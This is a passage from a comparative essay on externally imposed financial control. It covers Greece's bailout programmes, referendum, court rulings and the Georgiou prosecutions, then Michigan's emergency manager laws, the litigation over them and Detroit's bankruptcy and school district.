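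The new prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, refused to carry out the programme or to deal with the troika under that name. He soon faced a cash shortage, which the ECB could make worse. In February 2015 the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for its ordinary loans to banks. It had accepted such low-rated bonds only because Greece was in a programme that seemed likely to succeed. Greek banks then depended on emergency loans from the Bank of Greece, and the ECB's governing council could cap the total.

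Talks broke down, and on 27 June Tsipras called a referendum for 5 July on the lenders' latest proposal. The next day the ECB froze the cap on emergency loans at about €89 billion, as depositors queued at cash machines. The government closed the banks for three weeks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 30 June the second programme expired and Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF.

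The ECB's defenders point out that its rules allow emergency loans only to solvent banks with adequate collateral. Greek banks' solvency depended on a government about to default, so a strict reading might have required the ECB to withdraw the loans altogether. Critics reply that an unelected institution, which was also negotiating for the lenders, set the conditions under which people voted. Both points are sound. The ECB could not have avoided influencing the vote once the banks depended on its loans, because raising the cap would also have helped one side.

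Voters rejected the proposal by 61.3 percent to 38.7, on a turnout of about 62 percent. The government had said that a no vote would strengthen its position in the talks, while several European leaders had said that it would mean leaving the euro. The ballot paper did not mention the euro, and polls showed that most Greeks wanted to keep it. The result therefore gave Tsipras a mandate to refuse the terms, but not to leave the euro, which was the likely consequence. Nor could the referendum oblige the eighteen other euro-area governments to lend more, since they answered to their own voters and some needed their parliaments' consent.

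A week later, at a summit on 12 and 13 July, Tsipras accepted terms that were stricter in several ways. Greece had to pass two packages of laws before talks on a third loan could begin. It also had to agree with the lenders on all draft laws in the relevant areas before presenting them to the public or to parliament. This was the closest Greece came to having a fiscal control board, which has a similar power over a city's budget.

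In a speech published by CounterPunch (2015), Zoe Konstantopoulou, the Speaker of parliament and a member of Syriza, told members that the lenders in effect wanted her to hand over a seal marked "Greek Parliament". Parliament passed both packages in July. Proto Thema's *Terms for 3rd memorandum passed by Greek parliament* (2015) reported that parliament approved the third memorandum on 14 August mainly thanks to the opposition, since 44 Syriza members did not vote for it.

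Tsipras then resigned and called an election for September. Syriza won again with 35.5 percent, while the party its rebels had founded to oppose the deal fell just short of the 3 percent needed to enter parliament. Voters had endorsed a leader who had just accepted terms they had voted against, or had at least preferred him to the alternatives. Turnout fell from about 64 percent in January to under 57 percent.

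Syriza went on to govern much as its predecessors had. In May 2017 its majority passed another omnibus austerity bill by 153 votes to 128, according to Proto Thema's *Greek parliament passes 4th memorandum amid heated debate* (2017). The bill included pension cuts due to start in 2019. In December 2018, after the loans had ended, parliament repealed those cuts with the Commission's agreement.

### What the courts did

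The Council of State ruled on the first memorandum in February 2012, after the Athens bar association and public-sector unions challenged the law. It upheld the pay and pension cuts, citing the emergency. Most of the judges held that they could not review the memorandum itself, because it had no direct legal effect until Greek authorities enacted its measures. Any legal obligation to follow it could come only from the later loan agreement.

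The unions had also challenged the Council decisions ordering Greece to make the cuts, but the EU's General Court dismissed their case in November 2012. It reasoned that the decisions did not directly affect the people whose pay was cut, because Greece had some choice over how to put them into law. Greek pensioners therefore could not challenge the EU's orders in Luxembourg, nor could they challenge the memorandum in Athens, since it was not law. They could still challenge the Greek statute, but in 2012 Greek judges accepted the government's argument that the emergency justified it.

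By June 2015 the judges were less willing to accept the emergency as a justification, and the Council of State struck down the 2012 pension cuts. It accepted that the government had needed to act at once in 2010, but said that by 2012 the government had had time to study how the accumulated cuts would affect pensioners' living standards and had not done so. The court did not object to cutting pensions as such. To protect the budget, it applied the ruling only from its date onward, except for people who had already sued. The government did not restore the pensions, and in May 2016 it replaced the pension system. In 2020 the court found that pensioners were owed the difference for the eleven months in between, and the government paid out about €1.4 billion that October, nearly eight years after most of the cuts had begun.

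People who sought damages from EU institutions mostly lost. In 2015 the General Court rejected a claim by private holders of Greek bonds, who objected that the ECB's own holdings had escaped the 2012 debt restructuring. The most important ruling came in 2016 in a Cypriot case, Ledra Advertising. Depositors had lost money in a bank rescue that formed part of Cyprus's memorandum. The European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission remains bound by the EU's charter of rights when it negotiates a memorandum, and can be liable for damages if it signs one that breaches them. But the court held that the losses were a proportionate way to protect the banking system and awarded the depositors nothing. In 2020 the same court ruled that nobody can sue the Eurogroup, the meeting of finance ministers that decided on the loans, because it is an informal body.

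### The European Parliament's inquiry

The European Parliament had no vote on the Greek loans, but it held an inquiry into the troika. In January 2014 its economic committee questioned Olli Rehn, the economic affairs commissioner, and Jean-Claude Trichet, who had led the ECB when the first programme began. According to a note by the Council of the European Union (2014), most speakers at a Brussels debate before the final vote on the inquiry criticised the troika's lack of democratic legitimacy, and these critics came from both lending and borrowing countries.

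In March 2014 the European Parliament adopted its *Enquiry report on the role and operations of the Troika* by 448 votes to 140, with 27 abstentions. Parliament found that the troika was an improvised body with an unclear mandate and no proper basis in the EU treaties. But it also accepted that the loans had prevented disorderly defaults, which might have done even more harm.

The European Commission welcomed the resolution in its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution on the enquiry* (2014) but did not have to act on it. A year later, the third Greek programme kept the same three institutions and added the euro area's rescue fund as a fourth.

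### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece's creditors wanted reliable statistics, and in August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent his career at the IMF, became the first head of a newly independent statistics agency. That November he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP, up from an earlier estimate of 13.6 percent. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted his figures and, according to Euro2day's *Eurostat*, has accepted Greek budget data without reservations ever since, after years of repeatedly questioning them. Elected governments had failed for a decade to produce reliable statistics, and this is one of the clearest successes of the override.

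In 2011, Greek prosecutors began to investigate Andreas Georgiou, the president of the statistics agency ELSTAT, for allegedly inflating the deficit and so harming the state. The accusation appealed to politicians on both left and right, because if the true deficit had been smaller, Greece might not have needed the loans or the cuts. Courts cleared him of this charge several times, but prosecutors kept reopening it, and in 2016 they started another investigation that also covered Eurostat officials. Xafa (2025) points out in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* that Greek governments meanwhile went on using his figures.

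A second case concerned Georgiou's publication of the revised figures without a prior vote by the agency's board. He argued that the European code of practice for statistics makes the head of an agency solely responsible for its releases. A court acquitted him in 2016, but an appeals court convicted him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. Even if Greek law required a vote, it is hard to see why a board should vote on the size of a deficit.

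In a third case, a former official of the old statistics office sued him for publicly defending his figures. The courts found him liable for "simple slander", an offence under Greek law that can include true statements if they damage someone's reputation. According to the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021), they ordered him to pay damages and to publish parts of the judgment as an apology.

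Outside courts and professional bodies helped to reverse these decisions. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial in the second case, and in May Greece's Supreme Court annulled the slander ruling. The Greek government challenged the European judgment in June and withdrew its challenge in July, according to Amstat News (2023), the American Statistical Association's magazine. The Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to reopen the case about the vote, and in September 2026 it annulled that conviction too, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026). Georgiou had spent fifteen years defending himself for publishing correct numbers. The creditors' pressure had put an independent statistician in office, but it could not protect him from a backlash in the Greek courts.

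### Trust in Greek and European institutions

In autumn 2009, nearly half of Greeks told Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion poll, that they tended to trust their parliament, and about 60 percent trusted the EU. By 2012, trust in parliament had fallen to about 10 percent and trust in the EU to about 20 percent. When the loans ended in 2018, trust in parliament was still only around 15 percent, and about a quarter of Greeks trusted the EU. Trust in parliament roughly doubled after the 2019 election but remained well below its 2009 level.

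The override probably does not explain the whole fall in trust. The European Social Survey, an academic poll, found that Greeks' trust in parliament had already dropped considerably between 2004 and 2009, before any loan. Trust also fell almost as far in Spain, which borrowed from the euro area only to rescue its banks and kept much more control over its budget. Both countries had mass unemployment and corruption scandals, which probably explain much of the decline, though Greeks who lost jobs or pensions under the memoranda had reason to blame the lenders as well.

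### Two readings of the politics

On one reading, the override discredited Greek democracy. In 2009 and January 2015 voters chose parties that opposed the programme, and in July 2015 they voted against it directly, but they got it each time. A party whose members attacked immigrants sat in parliament for seven years. Turnout in national elections fell from about 71 percent in 2009 to 58 percent in 2019. Part of that fall reflects emigration rather than disillusionment, because the electoral roll includes many Greeks who live abroad and several hundred thousand people left during the crisis.

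The other interpretation is that the political system was strained but recovered. New Democracy won the 2019 election with almost 40 percent of the vote, and Syriza came second with 31.5 percent. Golden Dawn fell below 3 percent and lost all its seats, and in 2020 an Athens court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. Governments changed peacefully throughout. Greece kept the euro, which polls had shown most Greeks wanted even at the worst of the crisis.

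The second reading fits the election results after 2015 better, but the recovery was less of a return to pre-crisis politics than that reading suggests. Pasok, the party that took responsibility for the first memorandum, had not regained a fifth of its 2009 vote. Syriza became a mainstream party by carrying out a programme it had promised to scrap. Voters learned that changing the government would not change the main economic policy, and after 2015 many voted accordingly or stayed at home. Neither response shows that they considered the arrangement legitimate. It is also impossible to tell from Greece alone how much of the radical vote came from the override and how much from the depression.

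### The end of the loans and of enhanced surveillance

The third programme ended on 20 August 2018. Greece then came under enhanced surveillance, a closer form of EU monitoring that the Commission could extend by six months at a time. The Commission reported every quarter on whether Greece was keeping its reform promises. If it was, the euro-area governments released another part of their debt relief, mostly profits that their central banks had made on Greek bonds. Greece had also promised a budget surplus before interest of 3.5 percent of GDP every year until 2022, although the EU relaxed its budget rules during the pandemic. Some conditionality therefore continued until enhanced surveillance ended in August 2022, four years after the last loan.

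A lighter regime, post-programme surveillance, will last until Greece has repaid at least 75 percent of what it borrowed from the euro area. Some of those loans run to 2070. Commission staff review the country's finances regularly and can propose corrective measures, but they can no longer withhold loan instalments. Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus are under the same regime. The Commission's latest review found that Greece can repay its debt, according to Skai's *Key milestone for Greece as Brussels removes it from macroeconomic imbalances list*.

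In June 2026 the Commission also removed Greece from its list of countries with macroeconomic imbalances, such as excessive public or foreign debt. Greece had been in the more serious category, "excessive" imbalances, from 2019 to 2024, according to *The European Commission and the OECD acknowledge the significant progress* on Greek News Agenda, a government site. Greece still follows the budget rules that apply to every EU member, and its parliament now writes the country's budget within them.

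## Michigan's emergency manager law: powers, repeal by voters and re-enactment

An emergency manager in Michigan takes over the legal powers of the mayor and council, who stay in office but can do only what the manager or the statute allows. Greek members of parliament, by contrast, kept their legal powers, although the lenders decided most of what they passed. Michigan's voters rejected an emergency manager law in November 2012, and the state had a new one by the end of December.

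### From the 1990 act to the referendum

Before 1988, Michigan's courts could put a city in financial trouble under a receiver. The legislature then let the state appoint a financial manager instead, and in 1990 it replaced that law with Public Act 72. Under the 1990 act, according to federal judge Steeh's 2014 ruling in *Phillips et al v. Snyder et al*, a challenge to the later emergency manager law, the manager controlled the finances and could renegotiate contracts, while elected officials kept control of administration and policy. The state used the act in Flint, Pontiac, Hamtramck and several smaller places, and in Detroit's school district.

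A court ruled that Detroit's school board, not the manager, decided what the schools taught, and Steeh suggests that this ruling may have prompted the next law. Public Act 4, which Republican governor Rick Snyder signed in 2011, let a manager act for the elected body on all matters, policy as well as money, and temporarily change the terms of employees' contracts without their consent. Supporters argued that a manager who controls a budget but not the departments can order savings that nobody carries out.

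Opponents of Public Act 4 collected over 200,000 signatures for a referendum. The law's supporters objected that the petition's heading was in the wrong type size, and the dispute reached the Michigan Supreme Court before the question went on the ballot. Officials certified the petitions on 8 August 2012, which suspended the law until the vote. The 1990 act came back into force the same day, and the state reappointed all its managers under it, as Rogers (2016) recounts in the appeals court's opinion in *Phillips v. Snyder*. In November about 53 percent of voters rejected Public Act 4, but the vote removed none of the managers.

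### The replacement and its appropriation

Officials certified the result on 26 November, according to the legal website Justia, and Snyder signed Public Act 436 on 26 December. The legislature had passed it in the lame-duck session, using a bill first proposed a year earlier to create boards that would oversee cities after their managers left, according to MichiganVotes' *2011 Senate Bill 865 / 2012 Public Act 436*.

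The new act let local governments choose among remedies and remove a manager after 18 months, neither of which Public Act 4 had allowed. Supporters could fairly say that these changes answered some of the voters' objections, but the act also restored the manager's full powers over local government, the main thing the voters had rejected.

Michigan's constitution lets voters force a referendum on most new laws, but not on acts that appropriate money for state institutions. In 2001 the state's supreme court applied this exception to a concealed-weapons law that included $1 million for the state police. Public Act 436 gives the Treasury $780,000 to run the law and pay managers' salaries, and $5 million for consultants, lawyers and help with bankruptcies. These were real costs, but the appropriation also meant that opponents could not force a referendum as they had in 2012. They could still propose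 a repeal through an initiative, but that requires signatures equal to 8 percent of the last vote for governor, compared with 5 percent for a referendum, and the law stays in force in the meantime.

### How the state declares an emergency

Under the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 436* (2012), a takeover starts with a preliminary review by the state treasurer or, for a school district, the state superintendent. The act lists eighteen events that can trigger a review, including a payroll more than a week late, a missed pension contribution, a bond default, a late audit, and a request from the council itself. A credit rating of BBB or lower is also enough, although BBB is still investment grade. The act also allows a review whenever the treasurer alone thinks other facts point to financial stress. No trigger depends on why the city is short of money, although the case for a takeover depends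 heavily on the reason.

If a board of state officials finds that financial stress is probable, the governor appoints a review team. The team has 60 days to report, with a possible 30-day extension, and must hold at least one public meeting in the city. It can find a financial emergency based on a single listed problem, such as a persistent deficit, if it thinks the problem threatens essential services. The governor then has ten days to decide whether an emergency exists.

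A city that disputes the governor's finding of a financial emergency can ask for a hearing, but the treasurer or a deputy conducts it. The treasurer's office also carries out the preliminary review, and the treasurer or a deputy sits on the review team. By a two-thirds vote, the council can appeal to a state court, which may overturn the finding only if it is arbitrary or lacks substantial evidence. A mistaken finding therefore gets little independent scrutiny.

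After the governor confirms an emergency, the council has seven days to choose one of four options:

- a consent agreement, in which local officials stay in charge but accept conditions set with the treasurer
- an emergency manager
- "neutral evaluation", which is mediation with creditors lasting up to 90 days
- a Chapter 9 bankruptcy, if the governor approves it

If the council does not choose, the city goes to mediation. The state has final authority over all four options. The treasurer alone can declare that a city has breached its consent agreement, and the governor can then appoint a manager. The treasurer can also reject a mediated settlement that saves too little. Still, the choice made a difference. In the law's first two years, Inkster, River Rouge, Royal Oak Township and Pontiac's school district all signed consent agreements, according to Steeh.

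### What a manager can do

An emergency manager needs five years' experience in business, finance or government budgets, and the governor can dismiss the manager at any time. The state pays the manager's salary and may supplement it with money from private donors.

An emergency manager's authority overrides that of every other local officer or body, and the city's charter does not limit it. The manager can rewrite the budget, abolish departments, adopt or repeal ordinances, and reject or change any contract. Before changing a union contract, the manager must meet the union, and both the manager and the state treasurer must find that the change is necessary, temporary and not aimed at particular classes of employees. The manager can sell city property if the sale is in the manager's financial plan or the governor approves it, and can remove the pension fund's trustees if it is less than 80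 percent funded. With the governor's approval, the manager can dissolve the city, subject to any local vote that state law requires.

A manager cannot impose a new tax without an election, or sell a utility that supplies light, heat or power without majority approval from voters. The restriction on utility sales does not cover water.

The act protects bondholders more than employees. The manager's financial plan must provide for paying the city's bonds in full, and the manager can impose new terms on a union but can only negotiate them with bondholders. This is partly because federal law bars states from forcing losses on a city's creditors. Unless the city goes bankrupt or its creditors agree to a deal, the savings have to come mostly from workers, suppliers and services.

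The mayor and council lose their pay unless the manager restores it. If they disobey the manager's orders, the manager can lock them out of their offices and email, and the governor can remove officials who fail to comply with the act. The manager has broad immunity from damages claims. When the attorney general defends the manager in court, the city pays the costs.

Every three months, the emergency manager must publish his contracts and his spending decisions of $5,000 or more. He must also hold a public meeting on his financial plan, though under the act he does not need the public's approval. Residents can find out what he has done, which gives the arrangement some throughput legitimacy, but he has no duty to answer their objections.

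### What the council can still do

The council can object only to changes to union contracts, borrowing, and sales or transfers worth $50,000 or more. It has ten days to object, and silence counts as approval. If it objects, it has another seven days to propose an alternative that would produce "substantially the same financial result". A board of state officials then picks whichever proposal it thinks better serves the public in that city.

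If a manager wants to sell a parking garage for $2 million, the council can propose selling a different property or cutting something else, but its alternative has to raise or save about $2 million. It cannot propose that the city save less or that creditors wait. It also has no right to object to the manager's decisions on the budget, staffing, ordinances or agreements with other governments to provide services.

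After a manager has served 18 months, the council can remove him by a two-thirds vote. Where the mayor has a veto, the mayor must approve too, unless the council has enough votes to override. The city then has ten days to negotiate a consent agreement, and if it fails, it enters mediation with its creditors. Before 18 months, the council can only petition the governor. For managers already in office when the act took effect in March 2013, the 18 months were counted from that date. As the act is worded, the period runs separately for each manager, so a governor who replaces one at 17 months apparently gives the successor another 18.

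A city ordinarily leaves emergency management when its finances "have been corrected in a sustainable fashion". The act sets no numerical test for this, and the governor decides whether a city has met the condition. The manager must leave a two-year budget, which the council cannot amend without the state treasurer's consent. The council also cannot change the manager's ordinances for a year. The governor may appoint a transition board that can veto budgets and union contracts. The act sets no end date for the board, although Benton Harbor's board voted to return control to the city and closed in July 2016.

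### Which cities the state took over

Michigan says that it takes over cities because of their finances. *Municipal Takeovers*, the University of Michigan study, tested this claim on the 11 cities that came under emergency management between 1990 and 2017. Sara Hughes and two colleagues at the University of Toronto combined measures of distress, based on the state's criteria, into a single score. They then checked how many of the 11 cities they could identify from that score and from each of three other characteristics.

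| Measure | Share of takeovers it identified | Cities out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined financial stress score | 45% | 5 |
| Median household income | 55% | 6 |
| Share of Black residents | 64% | 7 |
| Reliance on state revenue | 82% | 9 |

The percentages come from Michigan News, the university's news service, and the city counts are calculated from them. The researchers had expected at least one financial measure to identify all 11 cities, but none did. They concluded that financial distress was not the only basis for the state's decisions, and perhaps not the main one. They did not determine whether the pattern came from racial bias, a badly designed policy or wider political motives.

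The evidence on race is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the share of Black residents correctly identified only two more cities than the financial score did. The figures also leave out false positives, and a measure that flagged half the cities in Michigan would probably catch most of the 11. The study claims only that race, income and state revenue did better than most of the financial indicators. Reliance on state revenue, the strongest predictor in the study, is arguably a sign of financial weakness, since a city with a small tax base is exposed whenever the state cuts its aid. The state would also have more of its own money at stake in such a city, which makes this predictor the easiest for the state to defend.

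Evidence from the lawsuit against the act points more directly to race. Michigan used to score its cities' finances from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more put a city in line for a review. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, six of the seven mostly minority communities that scored 7 got managers, while none of the twelve mostly white communities that scored 7 or higher did. The state replied that these scores, from 2009, were too old to be evidence about the 2012 act, and that the law does not mention race. After the state won on appeal, Snyder's press secretary told Pluta (2016), a public radio reporter, that "it is just a process and no one is being singled out".

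The plaintiffs also calculated that 52 percent of Michigan's Black residents, but about 2 percent of its white residents, lived under a manager, a consent agreement or a transition board. These percentages show who lost local control, but they are weak evidence of how the state chose cities. Detroit alone had about two-fifths of Michigan's Black residents, so most of the 52 percent comes from one decision about a clearly insolvent city.

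Hughes and her colleagues also searched media coverage for changes to drinking-water services. They found such changes in six of the 11 cities, including Flint, and in none of ten similarly stressed cities that had kept their elected governments. The most common were higher rates, shutoffs for unpaid bills, and privatisation of water services or infrastructure, all meant to save money. The researchers say the changes led in many cases to poor water, unreliable service or higher bills.

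If the two groups had been equally likely to see such changes, a split this lopsided would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. News coverage may be a better explanation than chance. Reporters pay more attention to a city under a manager, and they might never report a rate increase passed by an ordinary council. I would be surprised if none of the ten comparison cities had raised water rates over the period. I trust the finding more for privatisation, which is hard to miss, than for rates.

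### The challenge in federal court

Voters and local officials sued in March 2013, the day before the act took effect. They argued that a vote for a council with no power is not really a vote. Judge Steeh was somewhat sympathetic, writing that if the right to vote means anything, the elected official must have the powers of the office. But he found no Supreme Court precedent that went so far, and in November 2014 he dismissed eight of the nine claims. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in September 2016.

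Rogers, writing for the appeals court, held that the US Constitution does not require a state to let people elect their local officials. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1967, in another Michigan case, that the state could appoint the members of a county school board. He reasoned that the Constitution protects the right to vote on the same terms as other people in the same city, and that residents of Detroit and Flint still had that right. It made no legal difference that people in the next town were voting for a council that could govern.

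That left a very easy test for the state to pass, which was whether the law had a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. Rogers thought it plainly did. He added that elected officials had usually led these cities into trouble, but the test did not require the state to prove it. The rest of the challenge failed for similar reasons:

- The Constitution guarantees every state a republican form of government, but courts mostly leave that guarantee to Congress and the president, and no court had used it to strike down the way a state organises its cities.
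- The Voting Rights Act forbids racially discriminatory voting rules, but the appeals court had already held that it does not cover a state's choice between electing and appointing officials.
- The legislature had not violated free speech by passing a new law after the referendum. Rogers wrote that it could have passed an identical one.

The court pointed out that residents could still vote against the governor and the legislators who had passed the act. This gives the override some input legitimacy, but at the state level. The plaintiffs had objected to this because voters across Michigan now had a say in who governed Benton Harbor, while Benton Harbor's voters had no such say over other cities. I think the plaintiffs had the stronger democratic argument, though the court was probably right about the law.

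Steeh had let one claim go ahead, which alleged that the state chose cities by race. He wrote that the act gave officials so much discretion that there was "a significant potential for discriminatory decisions". The plaintiffs could not appeal on their other claims while this one was pending, so they dropped it in 2015, keeping the right to bring it again. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Phillips v. Snyder*. The plaintiffs filed a new suit on race that December. By then most of the managers had gone, and Steeh dismissed most of the plaintiffs because their claims were moot or they had no standing. The two sides agreed to end the case in December 2018, soon after they began exchanging evidence, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bellant v. Snyder* records, and no court ruled on whether race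 had influenced the takeovers.

### The law in 2026

Public Act 436 is still in force. Counsel Stack's *Local Financial Stability and Choice Act* (2012), an entry in a legal database, lists it among Michigan's current statutes in 2026. But governors have stopped using its strongest power, the appointment of emergency managers. At the peak, managers ran about ten cities and several school districts, and by December 2016 they ran no cities, according to Gorchow (2016), the editor of a Michigan political newsletter. By mid-2018 the last school district no longer had a manager, and no governor appears to have appointed one since.

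The water crisis in Flint did more to end the use of emergency managers than the referendum or the lawsuits. Prosecutors charged two of the city's former managers with felonies in December 2016, and Gorchow reported at the time that people in the state capital were asking who would now take the job. Snyder still maintained that the law had worked everywhere except Flint, but he had begun to prefer stepping in earlier, with consent agreements that kept local officials in place. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the two managers in 2019, and courts threw out a new set in 2022.

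In 2016 a legislative committee on Flint suggested replacing the single manager with three people: a financial expert, an expert in running services, and someone to deal with the public. The proposal led to no legislation. Richard McLellan, a Republican lawyer, called the law's "singular focus on finances" a mistake. Democrats had long called for repeal, but they left the act in place in 2023 and 2024, when they held the governorship and both houses of the legislature. A future governor could still appoint a manager without any action by the legislature.

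## Detroit: a city bankruptcy and a school district under the same kind of manager

Detroit offers the best evidence for Michigan's emergency managers and some of the strongest evidence against them. Kevyn Orr ran the city for 20 months, took it through the largest municipal bankruptcy in US history, and left it with far less debt. Over roughly the same period, a series of managers ran the city's school district, Detroit Public Schools, and its deficit grew.

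### The city before Orr

Detroit had lost more than half of its peak population of nearly 2 million, and much of its tax base with it. Its elected officials made things worse in 2005 by borrowing about $1.4 billion to fill the city's pension funds and tying the debt to interest-rate contracts that later cost the city heavily. *Legacy Costs and Indebtedness of the City of Detroit* (Citizens Research Council of Michigan, 2011) reports that the city owed more than $14.1 billion by June 2010. The mayor soon warned that the city might run out of cash. A consent agreement with the state in 2012 did not fix the problem, and by 2013 about 40 percent of the streetlights did not work.

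Governor Snyder appointed Orr, a bankruptcy lawyer, in March 2013, the same month a federal jury convicted a former mayor of corruption. Orr filed for bankruptcy on 18 July. The city put its obligations at about $18.5 billion, according to Jones Day (2013), the city's law firm and Orr's former employer.

Bankruptcy let Orr propose losses for all creditors, including the bondholders he could not otherwise force to accept less. In December the bankruptcy judge, Steven Rhodes, ruled that federal law allowed the city to cut pensions even though Michigan's constitution protects them.

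### Who took the losses

The bankruptcy removed about $7 billion of debt and restructured another $3 billion, freeing about $150 million a year for services, according to the City of Detroit (2026). Figures in *Oral Opinion on the Record* (Rhodes, 2014) show that the main groups of unsecured creditors had very different outcomes.

| Creditors | Claim | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Retirees, for health care and life insurance | $4.3 billion | 10% |
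| Civilian pension fund, for its shortfall | $1.88 billion | 60% |
| Police and fire pension fund, for its shortfall | $1.25 billion | 59% |
| Holders and insurers of the pension borrowing | about $1.5 billion | 13% |
| Bonds backed by a dedicated property tax | $388 million | 74% |
| Other general bonds | $164 million | 41% |

Retirees' health care accounts for more than half of the $7 billion. The pension percentages come from an earlier estimate, and the city later argued that the true figures were much lower. The insurers of the pension borrowing also received rights to develop city property.

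Police and fire pensioners approved the plan with 82 percent of the vote and civilian pensioners with 73 percent, but rejecting it would have meant losing outside money and taking deeper cuts. Two groups of smaller creditors rejected the plan, one by 97 votes to 93, and Rhodes imposed it on them.

To do that, Rhodes had to find that favouring pensioners over other creditors was not unfair. He concluded that fairness was a matter of conscience, an approach that Credit Slips' *Detroit's Bankruptcy* (2014) suggested might become new legal doctrine. He reasoned that the city depended on its workers and that lenders could have known from the state constitution that pensions were special. An unelected judge was therefore deciding who should bear a loss, which is a question of values. But he did so in public and gave reasons, after hearing from the losers' lawyers and from retirees who objected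 in court. This gave the bankruptcy more throughput legitimacy than Orr's other decisions had.

### The grand bargain

Some creditors wanted Detroit to sell the collection of the Detroit Institute of Arts, a museum whose art the city owned. A team of mediators led by Gerald Rosen, the chief federal district judge in Detroit, instead raised money to protect both the art and the pensions. Charitable foundations promised $366 million over 20 years, and the museum promised $100 million. The state agreed to contribute $350 million over 20 years, which it paid as a lump sum of $194.8 million up front. These commitments totaled $816 million over 20 years.

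All of the money went to the pension funds. In return, the city transferred the art to a charitable trust, and the pensioners gave up their legal claims against the state. If those claims had succeeded, the state could have owed about $3 billion for Detroit's pensions, and perhaps also for the shortfalls of every other city in Michigan. Rhodes thought the state's payment was at the low end of reasonable. He put the retirees' chance of overturning his pension ruling on appeal at about 25 percent, and thought that even if they won, the city would have no money to pay them.

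Eric Scorsone, a public finance specialist at Michigan State University, told ProPublica that the bankruptcy court made the main difference in Detroit, and that the parties could have reached the grand bargain without it. He is probably right that the court mattered more than the manager's other powers. His second claim is harder to accept, because the foundations gave money when the bankruptcy threatened the art and the pensions, and only a court could bind those of the city's more than 100,000 creditors who refused to settle.

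Orr filed for bankruptcy, which the elected government had not done. But Michigan law also lets elected officials file if the governor agrees, so Detroit's success doesn't prove that a city needs a manager to go bankrupt.

### What residents lost

Civilian retirees lost 4.5 percent of their pensions and all future cost-of-living increases. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, a fixed pension loses about 18 percent of its buying power in ten years, so the lost increases will cost many retirees more than the cut. Police and fire retirees kept their pensions, but their annual increases fell from 2.25 percent to 1 percent.

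Some civilian workers also had to pay back interest. For years their pension fund had credited their savings accounts with its assumed return, even when it earned less. The plan recovered about $190 million of this interest and capped any retiree's combined loss at 20 percent of their annual pension. Rhodes acknowledged that the cuts would cause real and sometimes severe hardship. White (2014), a socialist critic, described Orr as "essentially a financial dictator" in *Judge approves Detroit bankruptcy plan*.

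In spring 2014 the city's water department began a campaign of shutoffs for unpaid bills, and it cut off more than 20,000 households during the year. Residents protested, and United Nations human rights experts criticised the policy. On 21 July the department, still under Orr, suspended the shutoffs for 15 days. On 29 July Orr handed control of the department to the mayor, Mike Duggan, who extended the pause to late August and made payment plans easier. In September Rhodes refused to order a longer halt, ruling that residents had no enforceable right to water service. The department had also disconnected people under elected mayors, and it continued to do so after Orr left.

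### Returning power to the mayor and council

Duggan took office in January 2014, and Orr let him run most daily operations but kept control of finances and the police. In September, when Orr had served 18 months, the council gained the legal right to remove him. Duggan, the council and Orr agreed that Orr would keep control only of the bankruptcy. When Rhodes approved the plan on 7 November, he relied partly on testimony from Duggan and the council president that they would carry it out.

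The plan took effect on 10 December 2014. Orr resigned and Snyder declared the emergency over (*Detroit emerges from nation's largest municipal bankruptcy*, Los Angeles Times, 2014). A state-appointed Financial Review Commission then had to approve the city's budgets, larger contracts and union agreements for at least three years. Rhodes objected to giving the mayor and council president two of its nine votes, because they would advocate for the city instead of overseeing it. Their votes also gave Detroit's voters a small say in the state's supervision of the city, which they had not had under Orr.

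### Five managers for the schools

The state had already taken over Detroit's schools once, from 1999 to 2005. After about three and a half years of local control, Governor Jennifer Granholm, a Democrat, appointed Robert Bobb to run the district's finances in 2009. He inherited a projected deficit of $259 million on a $1.2 billion budget (Aarons, 2009, *Decline and Fall*), and the district had lost about half its students in ten years.

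The next four managers were Roy Roberts; Jack Martin; Darnell Earley, who had previously managed Flint; and, from March 2016, Steven Rhodes, the retired bankruptcy judge. Martin left in January 2015, just as he reached the 18 months after which the elected board could remove him. Snyder replaced him with Earley, which restarted the 18-month period.

The district's deficit was $83 million in 2012, after it issued $231 million of bonds to pay down the previous year's deficit. By January 2016 it was heading for a deficit of $335 million, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Detroit Public Schools Financial Crisis* (2016). The managers had refinanced short-term loans over longer periods and left pension contributions unpaid. The district owed $3.5 billion, and its debt payments and retirement costs took up 60 percent of the state's per-pupil grant. The council, a nonpartisan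 research group, concluded that the emergency manager law had not worked for the district.

Enrolment roughly halved again between 2009 and 2016, to under 50,000, partly because of the managers. According to Grand Valley State University, the district's manager signed an agreement with a state university in 2011 that moved fifteen of the weakest schools to a new state-run authority. The legislature never wrote the authority into law, and the schools went back to the district in 2017. Members of the elected board, who had lost most of their powers, called themselves the "board in exile".

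The buildings were also in poor condition. In January 2016 teachers published photographs of mould, rodents and a buckled gym floor. Michigan bans teachers' strikes, so many teachers called in sick instead, and on one day they closed more than 80 of the district's roughly 100 schools. Duggan sent in city inspectors, who found widespread building code violations. In May, after Rhodes warned that the district could not pay teachers beyond June, another sick-out closed nearly every school.

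### Would an elected board have done better?

Defenders of the managers say the district's finances would have collapsed whoever was in charge. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Detroit Schools Fiscal Decline Began Before Emergency Manager* points to the turmoil of the decade before 2009. But that decade is a poor test of elected boards because the state ran the district for more than half of it.

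The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Public School Enrollment Trends in Detroit* (2016) has stronger evidence. Between 1990 and 2016 the city's population fell by 34 percent, but the district's enrolment fell by 73 percent. New state laws had created charter schools, which are publicly funded but run separately from the district, and made it easier for pupils to enrol in neighbouring districts.

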